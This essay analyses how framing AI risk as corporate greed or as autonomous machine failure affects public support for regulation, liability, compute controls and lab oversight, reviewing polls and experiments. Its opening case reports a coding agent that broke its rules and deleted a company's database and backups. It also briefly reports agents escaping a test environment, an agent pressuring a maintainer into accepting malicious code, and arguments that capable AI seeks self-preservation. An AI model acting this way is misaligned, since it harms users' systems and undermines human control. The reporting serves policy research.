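# How Blaming Companies or Blaming Machines for AI Risk Affects Public Support for AI Policy

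## What it means to blame companies or to blame machines

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where the danger comes from. Some blame people, including companies that rush out products for profit, criminals who use AI, and governments that use it to control their citizens. Others blame the AI systems themselves, which may act against their instructions or in ways nobody intended. Social scientists call these ways of describing an issue frames. Campaigners and pollsters care about frames because they may change how many people support laws on AI. No published experiment seems to have compared these two frames and measured support for all the main kinds of AI policy, so the evidence comes from studies that each test one part of the question.

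### One deleted database, two explanations

On April 24, 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and customer records, lost its main database. The company was using Cursor, an AI coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A coding agent can run commands and use other software as well as answer questions. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with a login credential. It found a digital key to Railway, the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of stored data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and its backups. Railway later restored the data.

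It is easy to tell this as a story about a machine. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent ran a destructive command anyway. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that it had acted "entirely on its own initiative", as Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list of the rules it had broken. (Live Science cautions that a model can generate text like this without understanding what it did.)

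Crane's post also blames companies. He wrote that the whole industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building the protections to make that safe. Cursor was heavily marketed, earlier reports had described it ignoring its users' rules, and Railway's setup carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. In this account, several firms sold something unsafe, and Crane called the result "not only possible but inevitable".

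The facts in the two stories are compatible. As Brinsa (2026) writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the agent broke its written rules but never went beyond the access that people had given it. Most of the details come from Crane, an angry customer who had already called a lawyer. The company story also leaves open whether to blame Anthropic, Cursor, Railway, or PocketOS, whose working environment held the key.

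### The two frames and the account that joins them

In the human-misconduct frame, people cause the harm through greed, recklessness or malice, whereas in the autonomous-failure frame, the AI system causes it by acting against or beyond its instructions. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of 1,725 risks, makes a similar distinction. It sorts risks by whether a human decision or an AI system's decision causes the harm, with a further category for risks that arise from the two interacting. It separately records whether the harm arises before or after the system's release and whether it was intended, so a harm with a human cause can still be classed as an accident.

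Human misconduct covers at least three different complaints. In the corporate-greed frame, the culprits are AI companies that put profit before safety. In malicious misuse, they are people who use AI systems for bad purposes, such as fraud or building a weapon. In concentration of power, they are a few firms or states that use AI to watch and dominate everyone else. A story about a criminal user may even make the AI company look like another victim. Polls show considerable public fear of human misuse, but a person can fear that terrorists will use chatbots without blaming OpenAI.

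Much of what worries people in the autonomous-failure frame is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Reducing misalignment could increase the danger from misuse, because an AI that reliably does what people want will also do what bad people want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses this tradeoff for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans in virtually all intellectual work. The PocketOS deletion fits both frames, but the catastrophes that experts worry about might not fit both.

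In a mixed account, a reckless company puts a poorly understood system into use, and the system then causes harm by acting on its own. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, gives such an account in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). He says that the current agents cannot be trusted and that the companies are out of their depth. He compares the agents to cars with defective brakes, where people still hold the carmaker responsible for the failure.

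Many critics think the word "rogue" gives companies an excuse. Ahmed (2026) argues in *Going rogue* that human responsibility fades once the public believes that agents act autonomously, which suits the companies. Higgins (2026) says much the same in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has a similar view. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson sees humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. The column itself names the company as the actor, calling a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face".

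The critics' case is stronger on responsibility than on what the systems do. Ferguson argues that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. But the PocketOS agent did what its rules forbade. Ahmed also quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, on an agent that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute said that this kind of risk had appeared "without specific prompting". Someone can accept that description and still hold the developer responsible. Experiments would have to test whether ordinary readers do so, or whether the word "rogue" does lower the blame they put on companies.

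### How experts argue about misuse and autonomy

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in 2025) traces the arguments that guests made about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show popular with technologists. It covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared their work and settled the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

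Of those conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The researchers paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40.1% of the root disagreements, compared with the 28.6% expected from how often such claims came up. Forecasts accounted for 25.7%, compared with an expected 10.7%. Value judgments caused fewer disagreements than expected, and the guests mostly agreed that extinction would be bad.

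One of the questions that the researchers drew out of this material is whether the risk is human misuse or autonomous AI agency. Eight speakers on the optimistic side argued roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are tools that humans direct, and they have no will of their own.
2. The harms come from human decisions that AI enables or amplifies, such as surveillance, manipulation and weapons.
3. The danger to civilisation therefore starts with human misuse.

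Pessimists did not reply that people are harmless. Seven of them argued that powerful AI will end up with a few organisations or states, which will use it for surveillance and subjugation, perhaps permanently. Three argued that AI makes destructive abilities cheap enough for people who want to cause as much harm as possible. The main argument for autonomous danger appears under a neighbouring question, whether anyone can engineer an AI's motives, and 12 speakers made it:

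1. AI systems become vastly more capable than humans and pursue goals that do not match human welfare.
2. In pursuing almost any goal, they come to seek self-preservation and resources.
3. Most possible goals leave no room for humans, so a capable enough system displaces them.

Both camps worry about people misusing AI. According to Koçak and colleagues, the camps differ on whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems or adds to it.

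These optimists used the claim that "the danger is people" as a reason to worry less about extinction. A campaign that blames only companies might similarly lead its audience to think the technology would be fine if better people controlled it. The study can't settle whether it would, because podcast guests aren't a representative sample of voters and the study maps arguments without testing whether they persuade anyone.

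### Four kinds of policy

Proposals for governing AI fall into four rough families, and the two frames give different reasons for supporting them.

General regulation sets rules for how companies make, sell or label AI. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lets regulators fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). The corporate-greed frame should increase support for measures like this, since fines make cutting corners less profitable. People who fear an uncontrollable machine have a less obvious reason to care about labels.

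Liability decides who pays after something goes wrong. A separate EU directive, due in December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. The corporate-greed frame should help here too, but that depends largely on the legal standard. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Blaming greed suggests that it did fail, whereas blaming a machine that nobody could have predicted can sound like a defence. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, and the machine's unpredictability becomes a reason to hold it responsible. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* describes legal scholar Gabriel Weil's argument that developers should face strict liability because frontier AI belongs in the same class of dangerous activity as keeping wild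 animals. In Axios, law professor Ryan Calo says US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, so negligence matters more there for now. The kind of criminal conviction discussed in the Tech Policy Press article requires a human with a guilty mind, and an AI system does not meet that requirement.

Compute controls limit or track the chips, data centres or training runs that developers need to build AI. The US Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as inspections of facilities, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was negotiating the bill in November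 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. Fear of malicious misuse gives people a strong reason to support compute controls, at least when the feared user is a foreign state. So does fear of autonomous failure, because the most dangerous systems may need the most chips; one guest in the podcast study held that human survival depends on shutting down large chip clusters. Corporate greed gives a weaker reason, since a company can be reckless with chips it bought legally. Concern about concentrated power could lead people to support or oppose controls, which might restrain the biggest developers or might leave advanced AI to the few who have permission.

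Lab oversight means outside testing, audits, incident reporting or licensing for the companies that build the most advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests systems before their public release. People can argue for oversight under either frame, because a company that profits from a release is a poor judge of whether to go ahead, and tests might catch behaviour that the makers never intended. Three of the podcast guests added that a failure of superintelligent AI would allow no second chance, in which case compensation afterwards would be little use. The choice of frame should therefore matter least for lab oversight.

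All of this assumes that people favor remedies that match the cause of a problem, which they may not do. People alarmed by either story might support every proposed restriction, and then how alarmed they are would matter more than whom or what they blame.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

A framing effect is a change in people's opinions caused by how someone describes an issue. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what they read.

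Stories that blame companies usually describe different harms from stories that blame machines. A typical corporate-greed story is about a chatbot that harmed a teenager last year, while a typical autonomous-failure story is about a future superintelligence that kills everyone. If readers of the first story show more support for regulation, their answers would not show whether the reason was the company's greed or the kind, size, or date of the harm.

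A fair test of the two frames would change the cause of an incident and keep the harm the same. The PocketOS deletion would work well for this. Both groups would read about the same lost bookings, on the same weekend, at the same cost. One group would read that managers skipped a confirmation step to launch sooner, and the other that the agent ignored a rule the managers had written carefully. A third group should read no story, because without it researchers could learn whether one frame has more effect than the other but not whether either changes opinion. A fourth should read the mixed account, which is closer to how many real incidents look.

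Even a well-designed experiment can miss a message's effect if support for the policy starts out very high. When nine in ten people already favour a policy, few are left to persuade. This is called a ceiling effect.

### What each kind of study measures

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that poll answers depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. They also found that the vast majority of about 1,800 survey questions in a database were about what people think of AI, rather than how they feel or what they do. A poll can show that people who distrust AI companies also want more regulation, but not that the distrust makes them want it.

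A vignette experiment can test cause and effect. Participants read short stories whose details vary at random, then judge who is to blame or what should happen. Mock-jury studies apply this method to a legal case and ask for a verdict or an amount of damages. The weakness of these experiments is that participants respond to one short text, usually within minutes, and hear nothing from the other side. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often express the difference between groups as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and one group averages 0.3 points higher than another, the effect size is 0.2 SD.

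Campaigns tend to test messages with quicker methods. In MaxDiff, people see small sets of messages and repeatedly pick the most and least compelling. This produces a reliable ranking, but even the top message might change nobody's mind. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows which phrases please or annoy them. But people can enjoy hearing a company attacked without changing their views on liability law.

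Field evidence includes the votes, donations and petitions from real campaigns, and whether laws pass or fail. Unlike surveys, it captures how people behave when there is real opposition. But campaigns do not assign their slogans at random, and a law may pass because of its sponsor, its timing or a scandal that week rather than its campaign's slogan.

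## Whom the public fears and distrusts, according to polls

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked American adults which of two fears concerned them more. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% offered no opinion, and 2% volunteered that humanity would come to no harm.

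Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 people, according to *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a report on the poll by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. In a simple random sample of that size, chance could shift the 19-point gap by about five points either way, so fear of human misuse was clearly more common. This is a little surprising because Quinnipiac published the poll after warnings about rogue agents had set off a public debate, when fear of agents ought to have been high.

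### Fear of humans and distrust of companies

Many of the 52% who chose humans were also worried about AI systems. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and only 25% were not. At least a quarter of the sample must therefore have worried that AI systems might threaten human survival and worried even more about what people will do with AI. The 52% figure doesn't show that few Americans fear runaway AI. However, the survival question did not specify whether the systems would be acting on their own or on somebody's orders, so some of the 73% may have had human culprits in mind as well.

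The 52% also shouldn't be counted as support for the corporate-greed frame. Using AI "to do harm" suggests malicious misuse, and a company that rushes out an unsafe product doesn't intend the harm that follows. Someone who read about PocketOS's deleted database and blamed the AI firms for selling the agent too soon might well have told Quinnipiac that autonomous agents were the bigger worry, because nobody used that agent to do harm. The 33% could therefore include people who are furious with AI companies, and the 52% could include people who have no complaint about them.

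Quinnipiac's question about trust comes closer to measuring concern about corporate greed. In the poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", so 74% had little or none. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. More people distrusted the leaders than picked human misuse as the greater danger, so at least 22% of the sample must have distrusted the leaders without picking human misuse.

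Even this question doesn't show why people feel distrust. A person might think that AI executives are greedy or, as Gary Marcus argues, that they are sincere but lack the necessary understanding. The difference matters for policy because fines will be less effective against a company that is already trying its hardest and doesn't understand what it has built.

### What people say in their own words

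Answers to a two-way choice depend on the options offered, so it helps to know what people say when they are given none. In *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, part of a 2025 report, Pew Research Center asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits for society. Some 57% rated the risks as high or very high, and 25% said the same of the benefits. Pew then asked people to explain their ratings in their own words and sorted the answers into themes.

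Among those who rated the risks as high, the most common reason was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically (27%). Others cited damage to accurate information (18%), doubts about people's ability to control AI (17%), and criminal or other nefarious uses (11%). Pew describes no theme about companies or profit. The most common worry involves no human or machine wrongdoer and is closer to a worry about what people will do to themselves.

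Whether this reverses Quinnipiac's result depends on how one sorts the answers. Loss of control came up more often than nefarious use, at 17%, but much AI misinformation is the work of people who want to deceive, and adding the misinformation theme to nefarious use would give 29%. The control theme is also broader than fear of a rogue machine. Pew illustrates it with an answer from a man in his sixties who expected society to be too slow to regulate AI and manage its risks. His complaint was about governments and institutions, and he could have made it without believing that AI systems would disobey people.

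All these percentages also cover only the 57% who are worried. About 10% of all adults gave control as their main reason for concern, and about 6% gave nefarious use. Most Americans can choose between the two fears when a pollster offers them, but few seem to have either as their main thought about AI.

Companies came up much more often in an April 2026 study by the polling firm YouGov. An AI system interviewed 1,184 American adults, adapting its questions to each person's answers for up to 12 turns. YouGov sorted the conversations into 13 themes. Everyday usefulness was the most common, at 63%. Corporate responsibility and trust came up in 32% of interviews, work and the economy in 29%, long-term existential risk in 20%, and governance in 19%. One woman who wanted strict regulation expressed the corporate-greed frame, saying of the companies, "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced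 by profits".

But the interviews opened by asking people to imagine that they could speak to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, so it is not surprising that a third of them talked about how those leaders behave. It may be more telling that two thirds did not, despite the prompt. The interviews also over-represent people who are happy to chat with an AI, because YouGov's panel members opted in, and YouGov warns that they are not nationally representative.

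YouGov gives no percentage for misuse, but says more people mentioned it than mentioned AI's effects on social life. Feelings about misuse were strongly negative, scoring 3.1 on a ten-point scale where lower is worse. Existential risk scored lowest, at 2.5, and the one in five people who brought it up mentioned it about six times each. The interviewer chose the follow-up questions, which may explain some of the repeated mentions. YouGov's existential theme also covers AI escaping human control, people using AI as a weapon, and shifts in power, so it fits both frames.

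The difference between Pew and YouGov suggests that Americans have a low opinion of AI companies but seldom bring it up themselves. When asked simply about risk, they talk about lost skills and fake videos, but they will talk about profit and carelessness once somebody mentions the companies. If this is right, a message about corporate greed would mostly remind people of something they already half believe. It is unclear whether the reminder would change their views on policy.

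### Who people think should deal with the harm

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked 960 Americans who should address the potential harms of generative AI. They collected most of the answers in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Before answering, each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, somebody cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes, and it suggests one that uses a cereal containing nuts. Half of the participants read only the set-up and had to imagine what might go wrong.

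People answered the question about responsibility in their own words and could name any number of parties. Government and regulators came up in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7%, the users of AI in only 11.6%, and the general public in 7.1%. In 29.5% of answers, people thought that several parties should share the work. Participants often gave a simple reason for the companies' duty ("They built it") and wanted government to enforce it. One hoped that officials would "compel AI developers to put guardrails on their tools".

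Many of these participants wanted companies to fix the problem and expected that government would have to force them, so they did not treat the two as rival answers. This fits well with lab oversight and general regulation. It is weaker evidence about whom they blame, because people can expect someone to deal with a harm that someone else caused, as they expect the fire brigade to put out fires it did not start.

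Participants rarely mentioned malicious use when they described what might go wrong, which is surprising given Quinnipiac's 52%. Li and colleagues suspect their study design is the reason, since most of the scenarios asked people to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves misusing AI. Participants also seldom mentioned failures that begin inside a company, such as taking data without permission. They mostly mentioned problems a user can see, especially made-up facts and poor answers. If that is typical, advocates who blame corporate greed will have to explain the company's role before they can persuade people, who see chatbots make mistakes every day but never see managers decide to skip a test.

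AI users were overrepresented in the sample. Some 93% of respondents used generative AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite. The few non-users complained more about how companies gather data, so a sample closer to the general public might have been more critical of the industry. Li and colleagues also describe a different result from another survey of US adults, by David and colleagues, in which people gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. The wording may matter here too, since people may associate "governing" AI with governments and repairing a chatbot with the company that made it.

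### Whether people who distrust companies want more restrictions

For a campaign, distrust of AI companies is useful only if it leads to support for policy. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, looked for this link in a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Respondents came from online panels and matched census proportions for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and region.

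The researchers combined answers to several questions into an average score for each attitude. The two policy scores each came from three questions on a seven-point scale:

- Support for slowing AI down covered public campaigns for a slowdown and government regulation that would bring one about.
- Support for bans covered a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train it, and a global ban on developing sentient AI.

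Trust in companies was also measured with three questions: how far people trusted the companies, whether the creators of large language models "put safety over profits", and whether an AI's creators could control all its current and future versions. Perceived risk was the average response to four statements, including that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that robots or AIs might harm future generations.

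Bullock and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much support changes with one attitude when the others stay the same. They ran it first with trust scores and demographics, then again with perceived risk added. For each attitude, the table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower support is when the attitude score is one standard deviation higher.

| Attitude | Slowing AI, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk added | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk added |
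|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI down. The association was −0.27, meaning that someone whose trust was about 1.8 points higher scored about 0.4 points lower on the seven-point support scale. Controlling for perceived risk halved this association. Trust in companies was more weakly associated with opposition to bans, and that association disappeared after controlling for perceived risk. In a second version of the analysis, which measured trust in government with a single question, the association between company trust and views on bans was not significant even before controlling for perceived risk.

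The disappearance has two obvious explanations. Distrust may come first, so that a person who decides AI companies care only about profit concludes that their products must be dangerous and therefore wants a ban. Or fear may come first, so that a person frightened of superhuman AI wants a ban for that reason and also thinks badly of the people building it. Bullock and colleagues lean towards the distrust-first explanation and suggest that trust in companies may matter most through its effect on perceived risk, but their figures fit either explanation. Attacking companies as greedy could raise support for bans by making people more afraid, but only if distrust comes first.

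The trust score combines the two frames. The question about safety and profits is about greed, while the question about controlling every future version of an AI is about whether the machine will obey. Somebody could answer "no" to the second question while thinking the company entirely honest. Because the score averages the two, the table doesn't show which belief goes with wanting a slowdown.

Better evidence comes from the row for trust in AI technologies, which averages trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. Distrust of the technology is more strongly associated with support for both policies than distrust of companies is, and its link with support for bans remains after controlling for perceived risk. This suggests that the people who wanted AI banned in 2023 were mainly people who feared and distrusted the machines. That supports using the autonomous-failure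 frame, but only a little. People who trust the companies tend to trust the technology too (the correlation is 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the two are hard to separate. Someone may also distrust a chatbot just because it gets facts wrong.

### A larger survey with a different answer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did not find that people who distrust technology firms were more supportive of regulation. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the US. People with high trust in technology firms agreed slightly more than people with low trust, by 0.13 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers counted only whether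 people agreed at all, people with high trust were somewhat more likely to agree, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

Much of the apparent contradiction between Lundgren and Tallberg's findings and those of Bullock and colleagues comes from comparing the wrong numbers. Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis already accounts for perceived risk, so it should be compared with the columns of the table that include risk. In those columns, trust in companies has a modest link with support for slowing AI, which still needs explaining, and no link with support for bans.

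The policy question probably explains most of it. People who like the AI industry can easily agree that "AI requires regulation", since regulation might mean clear rules that help good firms sell their products, and executives often call for it. Slowing AI down or banning it would hurt the companies, so people who like them have a reason to object.

The two surveys' correlations support this reading. Distrust of companies goes with seeing AI as risky to almost the same degree in both, at 0.39 in Bullock and colleagues' data and 0.37 in Lundgren and Tallberg's. But perceived risk has a correlation of 0.60 with wanting to slow AI and 0.64 with wanting bans, compared with only 0.11 for agreeing that AI requires regulation. People who are afraid of AI and people who are relaxed about it mostly agree that there should be some rules, and they part company over stopping it. (The surveys measured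 risk differently, which may account for some of this. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk, and did not mention extinction.)

A ceiling effect doesn't explain this very well, even though nearly everyone favours regulation. Answers to the regulation question varied about as much as answers on slowing AI, so there was plenty of disagreement for trust to explain.

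The samples also differ. Americans made up only a seventh of the seven-country survey, and trust in technology companies may mean something different in India or South Africa, where people trust those companies much more than their governments. Careless answers could also hide a link. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. But the check was demanding, and dropping those people hardly changed the results of the survey's main experiment, so inattention is unlikely to be the only reason no link appeared.

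The effect of the surveys' dates is harder to judge, because American opinion has moved quickly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. In Bullock and colleagues' data, conservatives favoured bans slightly more than liberals did, at least before controlling for perceived risk, and that may well have reversed. Nobody seems to have repeated their analysis on newer data, and both surveys came before the rogue-agent warnings of 2026.

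### Who should write the rules

Distrust of companies does show up in an experiment within the seven-country survey. Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint design, in which people choose between invented policies whose features vary randomly and independently, so researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a policy's appeal. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

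People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, and only 2.9 points less likely if technology firms wrote it. The drop for firms was 5.7 points in Germany, 5.2 in the UK and 10.5 in China, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. Across all seven countries, people had no preference between firms and government for AI at work, but they preferred government for policing and warfare.

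In the US, the penalty for having technology firms write a rule was 2.8 points, and the rule's purpose mattered six times as much as who wrote it. That penalty is small for a country where, nine months later, 74% of adults had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. Part of the reason could be that "technology firms" is a milder phrase than "the leaders of AI companies". Many Americans may also distrust whoever would write the rules instead.

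People with low trust in technology companies preferred government rule-making more strongly than people with high trust, though even the high-trust group leaned slightly towards government. Lundgren and Tallberg present this comparison as exploratory, and they could not assign trust at random as they did the policy features. Still, read alongside the other surveys, it suggests that distrust of companies might have little to do with whether people want rules, and more to do with whom they want in charge of them and perhaps how strict the rules should be.

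In another exploratory result, people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs preferred government over firms more strongly than people with none of these advantages, by 8.6 points. They also cared less about safety compared with innovation, by 8.5 points. The people who most want to take rule-making away from companies may therefore be well-paid professionals, who are not the usual audience for populist campaigns against corporate greed. Political ideology made little difference to any of these preferences.

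### How much a message about greed could achieve

The link of 0.27 between distrust and wanting a slowdown in Bullock and colleagues' data may not be entirely causal. Even if it is, a message about corporate greed that lowered trust in AI companies by 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable effect for a short text, would raise support for slowing AI by only 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05 standard deviations. That is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and an experiment would need thousands of participants to detect it reliably.

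The same calculation for a message that raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations gives about 0.10 for slowing AI and 0.12 for bans. This suggests that alarming people would raise support more than angering them, but it rests on the same generous assumption. The strong link between perceived risk and support for bans may also come partly from asking for one opinion in two ways, since somebody who agrees that AI is likely to cause human extinction has nearly agreed already that people should stop building it.

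A message about corporate greed is also unlikely to lower trust much, because trust is already low. In a Quinnipiac poll, 3% of Americans said they trusted AI leaders a lot, 21% had some trust, 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none. Those with some trust may like the companies for reasons that a paragraph about profits wouldn't change.

However, a message can work without changing anyone's trust. It might remind people of their existing distrust while they think about a bill, or show how a law would restrain a company they already dislike. This seems possible from YouGov's interviews, in which people talked readily about corporate motives when the prompt mentioned the companies. A survey cannot detect such an effect, so greed messages could do better than the sum suggests. Bullock and colleagues call for experiments to test cause and effect.

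Those experiments should also measure trust in government. In the 2023 data, people who trusted government were more willing to slow AI, presumably because they expected officials to do it competently. Campaigns against corporate greed often add that the companies have bought the politicians. If that lowered trust in companies and in government by the same amount, then by Bullock and colleagues' figures a loss of 0.23 would nearly cancel the gain of 0.27.

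## Polls on lab oversight and limits on computing power

Most Americans want somebody to check advanced AI systems before companies release them, but the size of the majority depends on how the question is worded. The best evidence on wording comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit. The institute wrote the questions and ran the poll itself, recruiting people from opt-in web panels and weighting the results to match the electorate.

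The AI Policy Institute described government oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The table paraphrases the wordings in its *AI Toplines* (2026), which lists every question and answer.

| Oversight policy | Alternative or objection offered | What the wording stresses | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails for the most advanced models | No regulation, with users responsible for illegal acts | Bioweapons and AI evading human control | 78% | 8% |
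| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | Bad actors weaponising AI | 71% | 13% |
| Active government review before release | Helping US companies develop AI quickly | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Companies mostly test their own models | Whether companies should test themselves | 68% | 20% |
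| Required government review | Voluntary government review | Whether companies should have a choice | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process set up by the White House | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | Unspecified serious risks | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led safety standards | Companies write the standards and judge themselves | Whether companies should police themselves | 62% | 24% |
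| Government testing before release | Government influence over companies, slower development | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | 59% | 23% |

None of the eight wordings mentions greed, profit or cutting corners, so none uses the corporate-greed frame. Support averaged 65% for the three wordings about whether companies should police themselves and 66% for the three about weapons and attacks. On this evidence, drawing attention to companies' conduct rather than malicious misuse makes little difference to support.

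Only one of the eight wordings mentions AI evading human control, and it got the most support. That support may not be due to the autonomous-failure frame, because the question also mentions bioweapons, and anyone who rejected guardrails had to choose no regulation at all. When the institute later offered the same guardrails, described in the same words, against a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, support for guardrails fell from 78% to 66%. Changing only the alternative lowered support by 12 points, compared with a 19-point range across the eight wordings.

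### Why the survey is not a framing experiment

The institute says in its methodology section that it tested several of its framings with "split-sample experiments", in which each wording goes to a different random part of the sample. The detailed results don't fit that description, because in the AI Policy Institute's (2026) tables either 1,006 or 1,007 people answered each of the eight questions, so practically everyone answered all of them.

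Because the same people answered every question, the differences in support can't come from differences between groups of respondents. But earlier questions can influence later ones. If the questionnaire followed the published numbering, the first of the eight got the lowest support and the last two got the highest. Before reaching those last two, people would also have responded to three statements about controlling powerful AI, and read in one of them that there was "a serious risk of losing control". Some of the 78% may be due to that warning.

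The lowest figure, 59%, may reflect views of the government more than views of AI. That question described tests that the federal government was already carrying out with AI companies, and 65% of Republicans supported them, compared with 56% of Democrats. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (64%) supported drug-style review, which the question presented as a new process. Democrats may have disliked the Trump administration doing the testing. This would fit with Bullock and colleagues' finding that people who trust government are more willing to slow AI down.

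Support varied most among younger voters. Among those under 35, it ranged from 44% for a formal review process to 75% for mandatory guardrails, compared with a range of 64% to 84% among those aged 65 and over. Only 215 respondents were under 35, so each figure for that group could be off by seven points or more, but a 31-point range is too large to be due to chance. Campaigners testing whether a frame changes minds would probably learn more from younger voters, since most older voters favour oversight however the pollster describes it.

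Another question in the survey comes closer to accusing companies of misconduct. Respondents read about a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks, and were told that non-disclosure agreements currently stop many of them from speaking out. They also read the opponents' argument that employees could leak company secrets. Support was 69%, about the same as for the bill requiring safety tests, and 14% were opposed. So the suggestion that companies silence their staff didn't produce unusually high support.

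### Off switches and human control

The institute got its highest figures by asking people whether they agreed with three statements:

- "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" (86% agreed and 6% disagreed).
- There is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed (84% and 7%).
- AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them (82% and 8%).

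The figures for the control statements can't be fairly compared with the 59% to 78% for oversight, because the oversight questions all came with an alternative or an objection and the control statements had neither. The difference therefore doesn't show that fear of uncontrollable machines is the better argument. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The institute could have measured this by giving a random half of the sample an opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they know how to control it.

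The statements have other problems. The first doesn't define an off switch or give its cost. The second makes two claims, so someone who doubts the risk is serious but wants Congress to look into it has no good answer. The third would restrain companies because their machines might be uncontrollable, which makes it a version of the mixed account, and it got about as much support as the other two.

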